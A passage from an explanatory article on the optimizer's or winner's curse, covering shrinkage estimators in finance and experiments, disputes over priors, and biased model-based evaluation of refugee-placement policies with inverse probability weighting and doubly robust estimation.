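The saving shrinks as 1/n², faster than the error itself, so it disappears from the leading term as records accumulate. But a firm that adds more products while keeping 25 days of records for each still halves its error. (If all the true averages were exactly equal, the gain would persist at any sample size. Lam's theorem doesn't rule this out, because James–Stein estimation sets the amount of shrinkage from the data instead of following a preset schedule.)

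### Shrinking a covariance matrix

Ledoit and Wolf applied the same idea to portfolios in papers published in 2003 and 2004. They replaced the sample covariance matrix S with

(1 − δ)S + δF

where F is a simpler target, such as a matrix in which every pair of assets has the same correlation. For a fixed target, the δ with the lowest average squared error is v/(v + d). Here v is the total sampling variance of the entries of S, and d is the total squared distance between the target and the true matrix. Ledoit and Wolf estimate both from the returns, so the data set the amount of shrinkage.

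In the earlier example of 100 uncorrelated assets and 250 days of returns, the sample variances ranged from about 0.14 to 2.66, although the true variances were all 1. Shrinking them halfway to the correct target narrows the range to between 0.57 and 1.83. The table shows the approximate effect on the variance of the minimum-variance portfolio, as a multiple of the lowest possible variance.

| Covariance matrix | Forecast variance | Realised variance |
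|---|---|---|
| Sample matrix | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| Halfway to the target | 0.91 | 1.09 |

Both the forecast and the portfolio improve greatly. The example favours shrinkage because the target is exactly right, and shrinking fully to it would be better still. With a poor target, d is large and the best δ is small.

### Market prices as a prior for expected returns

To estimate expected returns, Black and Litterman started from market prices instead of past averages. Florencio (2026), in *Grounding Investor Views*, sets out the steps. If the market as a whole holds the best portfolio, with weights w, the formula for the optimal portfolio can run backwards to give the expected returns that would justify those weights:

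Π = γΣw

These implied returns are the prior mean, and the prior covariance is τΣ, where τ here is typically between 0.01 and 0.05. The investor then adds views, such as "asset 1 will beat asset 2 by one percentage point", each with its own standard error. An investor with no views holds assets in the market's proportions, and every departure from those proportions comes from a particular view.

In the earlier example, two assets each had a volatility of 20 per cent and their correlation was 0.9. Estimated returns of 6.5 and 5.5 per cent led to weights of 129 and −29 per cent. Now suppose the market holds the assets equally, with implied returns of 6 per cent each, and the investor's view is still that the first will return one point more than the second, with a standard error of 4 points. With τ at 0.05, the prior standard deviation of the difference is 2 points, so the view gets a weight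 of one fifth. The expected returns become 6.1 and 5.9 per cent, and the investor holds about 66 and 34 per cent.

With τ at 0.01, the weights would be 54 and 46 per cent. Florencio notes that τ is difficult to calibrate and that investors usually set the uncertainty of their views by ad hoc rules. Noguer i Alonso proves that equal weights, which don't depend on the data, are the best Bayesian choice for an investor whose beliefs don't distinguish between the assets.

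### A ban on short sales is a form of shrinkage

If one common factor dominates asset returns, the true minimum-variance portfolio may contain large short positions. A ban on short sales should then increase risk, yet in practice it often reduces it. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explained why. Let w be the minimum-variance portfolio under the ban. The optimality conditions are

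Sw = c**1** + λ

where c is a constant and λ is a list of numbers, one per asset. Each is zero for an asset the investor holds and zero or positive for an asset the ban keeps out. Now define an adjusted matrix:

S̃ = S − λ**1**ᵀ − **1**λᵀ

The weights add up to one, and λᵀw is zero because λ is zero wherever w is nonzero. So S̃w = Sw − λ = c**1**, which is the condition for a minimum-variance portfolio when short sales are allowed. Banning short sales with S therefore gives the same portfolio as allowing them with S̃.

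For example, suppose two assets have sample variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1.5. Without a ban on short selling, the investor holds 125 per cent in the first and −25 per cent in the second. With the ban, the investor puts everything into the first, as an unrestricted investor would if the covariance were 1 and the second variance were 3. The ban therefore has the same effect as lowering the largest entries, which are the most likely to be overestimates. If the sample figures are correct, however, the ban raises the variance from 0.875 to 1.

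For normal returns, Jagannathan and Ma also showed that S̃ is the maximum-likelihood estimate among covariance matrices whose minimum-variance portfolio has no short positions. Their original proofs contained an error affecting upper limits on the weights, which Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang corrected in *A Note on "Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios"*, and the results stand. In Jagannathan and Ma's empirical tests, the sample covariance matrix with short sales banned performed about as well as factor models and shrinkage estimators. An investor who already rules out short sales may therefore gain little from a more refined covariance estimate.

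### When the prior is wrong

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee of zero disappointment fails if the prior doesn't match the real distribution. In the example with three equally noisy options, the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the unadjusted forecast is 0.60 too high. A prior with a standard deviation of 2 makes the forecast 0.36 too high, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes it 0.36 too low. A prior that has the right mean but is too wide still improves the average forecast here, because taking the estimates at face value amounts to using a prior with infinite spread. A prior that is too narrow can make the forecast worse. If the true values had a standard deviation of 2, the unadjusted forecast would be about 0.38 too high, but a prior with almost no spread would make it about 1.5 too low. In the original example,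 a prior with the right spread also makes the forecast worse if its mean is too high by more than 1.2.

The choice can also depend on the prior. Project B beat project A because the prior had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A would win if the mean were above 0.67, or if the standard deviation were above 1.87.

Senn identified a subtler difficulty, which is that the right amount of shrinkage depends on how the options' true values are related. Suppose a firm tests several related compounds. Each compound's true effect has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and each measurement has an error variance of 0.5. The best result is 3 and the others average 1. If the true effects are independent, the posterior mean of the best compound is 2. But related compounds may share a class average, which the firm doesn't know. The table shows how the posterior mean then depends on the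 share of the prior variance that lies within the class.

| Share of variance within the class | 5 compounds tested | 100 compounds tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.06 | 2.25 |

All these priors agree about a compound tested alone, so experience with single compounds can't show which is right.

Heavy tails matter even more. Suppose 99 options in 100 come from a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, the rest come from a group with a standard deviation of 10, and every estimate has a standard error of 1. An estimate of 2 should become 1.0, but an estimate of 8 should become 7.9, because estimates that high come almost entirely from the second group. Suppose instead that all the true values have a standard deviation of 1, but one estimate in 100 is a blunder with a standard error of 10. An estimate of 2 still becomes 1.0, but an estimate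 of 8 becomes 0.08. A normal prior and normal noise, both with a standard deviation of 1, would turn the 8 into 4 in both cases, which is far too low in the first and far too high in the second.

Mudd and colleagues at Meta designed their method for the first of these cases. It gives each experiment its own prior variance and so shrinks unusually large effects less. In simulations, ordinary shrinkage was best when its prior was correct, but the new method did better when the prior mean was wrong or the effects were heavy-tailed, and it always beat unadjusted estimates. On 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by 12 per cent and the new method reduced it by 21 per cent. This is good evidence for shrinkage in online experiments, where a company has many comparable tests and can repeat some of them. The method would be a poor choice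 where extreme results mostly come from faulty measurement.

### Errors of unknown size

Christian Smith argues in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic. Correcting an estimate by Bayes' rule requires a prior and an error size, and for a speculative project the analyst may have no sound basis for either. Smith calls this kind of remedy a "wrong-way reduction" because it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is no easier to solve.

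Smith's example is treating people for light infections with certain intestinal worms. The evidence came from a study in a place with much heavier infections and different species of worm, so GiveWell's analysts applied a series of discounts to adjust for the differences. Nobody knows the standard error of an estimate that depends on a series of guesses like that. If the analyst comparing projects A and B had thought that A's standard error was 0.5 instead of 2, A's posterior mean would have been 1.6. The analyst would have chosen A and overestimated its value by 1.2 on average.

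In an online discussion of the essay, one critic argued that any particular prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend. The critic also argued that only the ranking of projects matters, and that the curse affects the ranking only when some projects are better understood than others. But charities do differ in this way. Another participant cited a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which shows that the top performer can predictably be the wrong choice when reliability varies enough. An estimate of 8 that is probably a blunder is an example.

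Smith suggested favouring projects that look good under several models. A critic replied that this rule suffers from a similar curse, since the project that passes the most models will have done so partly by luck in which models the analyst tried. The critic is right, but comparing several models with different faults can still reveal an error that an analyst using only one would miss. Smith accepts that Bayesian methods are technically correct and work where people can quantify everything that matters, so the dispute is largely about how often people can do that.

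How far a prior can be trusted depends largely on feedback. Meta can repeat an experiment and see whether its prior was any good, but a charity evaluator rarely learns the true effect of a programme. For this reason, GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its adjustments for the optimizer's curse are correct, and that it plans to give weight to expert opinion and track records outside the model. An analyst in that position can still work out which priors would reverse the decision. For projects A and B, this means asking whether such projects could plausibly average more than 0.67, or vary by more than 1.87, which is easier to argue about than an exact prior.

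## When does the bias survive more data and separate samples?

A newsvendor with records of demand can work out what any order would have cost on those days. Many organisations have less complete records. A resettlement agency knows whether a refugee found work in the city where it placed them, but not whether they would have found work in another city. To compare rules for placing people, which researchers call policies, analysts usually fit a model that predicts the missing outcomes. They choose the policy with the best predicted outcomes and often report those predictions as its expected benefit.

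Let Q(x, t) be the true average outcome when people with characteristics x receive treatment t, and let Q̂(x, t) be the model's prediction. If a policy gives treatment π(x) to people with characteristics x, the forecast is too high by the average of

Q̂(x, π(x)) − Q(x, π(x))

Ordinary sample splitting works if these errors are random, because a second model fitted to fresh data will make different errors, so its forecast for the chosen policy is right on average. But two models can share the same errors, and the second will then repeat the mistakes that made the policy look good. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin) gives two examples.

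### A straight line fitted to an outcome that falls

Suppose a treatment t, such as a dose, can take any value from 0 to 1. The outcome rises steadily from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.9, then falls steadily to 0 at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited records without noise, and past doses were random and evenly spread. Least squares then fits a line through the origin with a slope of

(1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95

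The line never turns down, so the analyst chooses t = 1 and forecasts an outcome of 0.95. The true outcome at that dose is 0, while a dose of 0.9 would have given 1. More data can't help, because the analyst already has all there is. Splitting the records into separate samples doesn't help either, because any random half gives the same line.

The line's mean squared error is 0.0325, or 39 per cent of the outcome's variance of 0.083. If the peak moves to t = 0.99, the error falls to 0.0033, or 4 per cent of the variance. But the forecast for t = 1 rises to 0.995, while the true outcome there is still 0. The model now fits better on average but gives a worse forecast for the decision it recommends.

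With one treatment variable, a simple plot would reveal the problem by showing outcomes falling from 1 to 0 for doses above 0.99. No such plot is available when there are dozens of personal characteristics and treatments, and a simple model can be wrong in many more places.

### Ridge regression with a rarely used location

The first example used the wrong kind of model. In the second, the model family includes the truth, but regularisation distorts the estimates.

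Suppose an agency can place refugees in location A or B, and has sent 99 per cent of them to B. A refugee's outcome is x plus noise in either place, where x is a personal characteristic with mean zero and variance one. The locations are therefore equally good for everyone. The analyst doesn't know this, so the model includes a weight on x and an extra weight on x that applies only at B.

For people at B, only the sum of the two weights matters, and the data show clearly that it is about 1. Two weights of one half have a smaller sum of squares than weights of 1 and 0, so the ridge penalty favours splitting the effect evenly. Only the few people at A provide evidence against the split.

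With an even split, the model predicts that someone with x = −2 will score −2 at B and −1 at A. The policy therefore assigns everyone with a negative x to A, and the model forecasts a gain that doesn't exist. The table gives results for unlimited data, a fixed penalty λ and a noise variance of 1. The extra prediction error is for people placed as they were in the past.

| Penalty λ | Weight on x | Extra weight at B | Extra prediction error | False gain |
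|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0045 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.0011 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who checked the first model on new records would find an average squared error of 1.0045 instead of 1, and would reasonably call the model accurate. A second model fitted to separate data with the same penalty would predict the same false gain. The policy does no harm here because the locations are equally good, so only the forecast is wrong.

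Unlike in the first example, more data removes the false gain here, as long as the analyst lowers the penalty as the sample grows. The penalty has to become small compared with the share of people at A, which is 0.01 in the table. Bastani and co-authors proved that the false gain can persist in arbitrarily large samples, but in their proof, placements at A become rarer as the sample grows.

### How common the practice is

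To see how researchers evaluate policies, Bastani and two co-authors searched *Management Science* for papers from 2015 to 2024 and found 875. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 111. They then confirmed by hand that 55 of these estimated a model from data, used it to choose a policy and reported an improvement.

Of those 55 papers, 53 evaluated the policy with a model. Thirty-five of these used the same model that chose the policy, and the others re-estimated a model of the same family. Twenty-five papers defended their forecasts by citing the model's predictive accuracy, and 19 by citing its stability. Only four used separate data to fit the evaluation model. Nine reported a confidence interval for the gain, but none of those intervals accounted for the search that produced the policy.

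The problem affects simple models as well as complicated machine learning. Thirty-five of the 53 papers used simple models such as linear or logistic regression, which are more likely to have the fault in the first example. The survey covers one journal and shows how the papers made their forecasts, but not how many of the reported gains were false.

### A simulation in which no policy can help

Refugee placement is a good test case because governments have used these methods to make real decisions. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019), which developed one of the algorithms, said that tests on historical data showed the algorithm could raise employment by 40 to 70 per cent among refugees in the United States and asylum seekers in Switzerland.

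Bastani and co-authors built an artificial version of the American problem, matching published figures for refugees' characteristics and for the share of people sent to each of 43 locations. They made each person's chance of finding work the average of a personal component and a location component. Suppose two refugees have personal components of 80 and 20 per cent, and two cities with one place each have location components of 60 and 10 per cent. Sending the first refugee to the first city gives the pair chances of 70 and 15 per cent, and swapping them gives 45 and 40 per cent. Both placements add up to 85, so when every location is full, a policy can change who is likely to find work but can't raise the expected number who do.

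In each simulation, a model learned from 33,000 past placements and then assigned 1,000 new refugees. Gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model used in the original refugee study, forecast a gain of around 60 per cent when the true gain was zero. A penalised logistic regression and a type of random forest also forecast false gains, though smaller ones.

Another research team had checked its forecasts by refitting its model to many resampled versions of the training data. In the simulation, this check left the regression's bias as large as before. It reduced the boosted trees' bias, but not by enough to make it small. It removed most of the random forests' bias, but the forests did worse in other versions of the simulation, so their result is not a reason to trust the check.

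The simulation shows that these methods can produce large estimated gains where no gains are possible. As Bastani and co-authors say, it can't show that the real policies fail, because in reality some refugees may do better in some places than in others.

### Inverse probability weighting

An analyst can avoid predicting the missing outcomes by using only the people who happened to receive the treatment that the new policy recommends. If past treatments were random with known probabilities, dividing each of these people's outcomes by the probability of the treatment they received makes them stand in for everyone else. The estimated average outcome for N people is

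(1/N) × sum of (outcome / probability), over the people whose treatments match

This is called inverse probability weighting. It is unbiased if every recommended treatment had some chance of being used, the outcomes in the evaluation records played no part in choosing the policy, and past assignment was random or depended only on recorded characteristics. If officials sent people with good prospects to certain cities for reasons they never wrote down, the estimate can be wrong.

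The main drawback is noise. Suppose 1,000 refugees each had an equal chance of going to any of 43 cities. A new policy would agree with the actual placement for only about 23 of them. If about a third of refugees find work, the estimated employment rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With two cities, about 500 placements would match and the standard error would be about 2 points. With 43 cities, a standard error of 1 point would require nearly 100,000 refugees.

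Bastani and co-authors call the resulting trap "medium data". With little data, a model is visibly unstable and nobody trusts it. With a great deal of data, inverse probability weighting is precise enough to show whether the model's forecast is right. In between, the model looks accurate and its forecast looks precise, but inverse probability weighting, though unbiased, is too noisy to show that the forecast is wrong.

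### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation, which Li also used, reduces the noise by using the matching people to correct the model's predictions. In the ridge example, the policy sends refugees with x = −2 to A, where the model predicts −1 and the truth is −2. Only one in a hundred of them actually went to A. That person's outcome is on average 1 below the prediction, and dividing this difference by the 0.01 probability of going to A gives a correction of −100. The estimate is then −101 for that person and −1 for each of the other 99, so the average is −2, the true value.

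A poor model therefore doesn't bias the estimate when the probabilities are known, but it adds noise. For refugees like these, with a noise variance of 1, the standard deviation per person is about 22 with inverse probability weighting alone, 14 with the wrong model and 10 with a perfect one. The name "doubly robust" refers to the broader property that, in large samples, the estimate is correct if either the probabilities or the model's predictions are correct. As in Li's experiments, neither property helps if the same outcomes were also used to choose the policy.

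### The refugee researchers' reply

Before publishing, Bastani and co-authors sent their criticism to the teams behind the two main refugee algorithms. One team responded by re-evaluating its 2018 results. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applies inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimation to the original placements and to a newer set covering all of 2016.

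The table gives gains in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The observed employment rate was about 34 per cent in both datasets. "Pooled" means the algorithm treated locations that received less than 1 per cent of refugees as a single location, which reduces noise.

| Data | Model's forecast | Doubly robust | Inverse probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
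| Original, pooled | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| 2016 | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| 2016, pooled | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |

Bansak and colleagues also tried other ways of estimating the assignment probabilities, a second doubly robust formula, and an algorithm that places refugees as they arrive. This produced 30 estimates in all, every one positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points. Six of the confidence intervals clearly included zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results, because the model's own forecasts were not consistently higher than the other estimates.

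That conclusion is stronger than the original data support. The model's forecast was 3.6 points higher than the doubly robust estimate, but that estimate has a standard error of about 7 points. The data are therefore compatible with no optimism and with optimism as large as the whole forecast gain. The 30 estimates share many of the same records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

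The 2016 data give better evidence. Bansak and colleagues estimated each refugee's assignment probabilities from recorded characteristics. Their doubly robust estimate of the gain was 8.6 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 14.0, compared with a forecast of 8.4. If the recorded characteristics capture everything that influenced placements, at least part of the gain is real.

### What remains in dispute

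The two teams disagree about what regularisation does. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models shrink predictions towards the average. Such a model might still identify which refugees suit which cities but understate how much the match matters, so its forecast would, if anything, be too low. Their newer model is also Bayesian, so its forecast should be right on average if the prior is reasonable.

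In the ridge example, shrinkage instead creates a difference between locations that doesn't exist. Boosted trees also gave the largest false gains in the simulation, even though they have the kind of built-in regularisation that Bansak and colleagues credit with protecting their forecasts. Regularisation can therefore push a forecast in either direction, and an analyst can't assume that it makes the forecast safe. The reply reasonably defends one application, but it doesn't justify model-based evaluation in general, because the reassurance came from the other estimators.

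A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because it measures outcomes under both the old policy and the new one. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports the first such trial of refugee matching. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly gave each eligible case either a recommendation from an early version of the team's algorithm, GeoMatch, or one made the usual way. The main analysis followed 2,000 cases for three years and compared the two groups as assigned, whether or not officials followed the recommendation.

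The improvement in employment is the best evidence that matching can work, but it doesn't confirm the size of the American forecasts, which concern a different country and short-term employment. An average benefit also doesn't mean that every group of refugees gains. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that, for some groups, matching on predicted employment could produce fewer jobs than the earlier placement policy would have, and proposes a way to adjust the algorithm's placements to address this.

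### Choosing policies whose benefits can be verified

An unbiased evaluation may still be too noisy to show whether a policy helps. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) propose taking the evaluation into account when choosing the policy. They look for policies with both a high expected gain and a high expected z-score, which is the estimated gain divided by its standard error.

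Suppose a company has offered a treatment at random to half of its customers, and will use inverse probability weighting to test a new policy on 200 of them, split into two groups of 100. In group 1, the treatment raises the outcome by 2 on average, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 5. In group 2, it raises the outcome by 1 on average, and the standard deviation is 15. Outcomes are measured from the midpoint between the treated and untreated averages. The table compares three policies with the random policy.

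| Policy | Average gain | Expected z-score | Chance that z exceeds 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.75 | 0.95 | 16% |
| Treat group 1, keep group 2 random | 0.50 | 2.00 | 52% |
| Treat group 1, treat 53% of group 2 | 0.51 | 2.03 | 53% |

Treating everyone is best for the customers, but the company would probably fail to show that it helps. If group 2 stays random, the old and new policies treat those customers alike, so their noisy outcomes drop out of the comparison. The last policy has the highest possible z-score. It moves furthest from random treatment where the expected benefit is large compared with the noise. More data can also hurt. With only group 1 in the test, treating everyone has an expected z-score of 2.00, and adding the 100 customers of group 2 cuts it to 0.95.

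Verification here gives up about a third of the possible gain. That may be worthwhile if a regulator or a sceptical manager will approve only a proven improvement, but it makes less sense for a company that can cheaply try the policy and watch the results. The method also relies on predicted benefits and variances. Errors in these can lead to a poor policy, but the final test is still valid if the company picks one policy before looking at the test outcomes.

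Analysts can also reduce the number of choices by pooling similar treatments, as Bansak and colleagues did with small locations. This adds some bias but reduces noise. Bastani and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Chernozhukov and others, who penalise policies whose value is hard to estimate and then compute valid confidence intervals for the chosen policy.

An organisation can estimate the highest possible z-score before testing any policy, because it has a simple formula. In the example above, the square of this z-score is a sum over all 200 customers, where each customer adds their group's squared benefit divided by four times the group's variance. The sum is 4.1. If the highest possible z-score is well below 2, no policy is likely to pass the test, and the organisation needs more data or a randomised trial.
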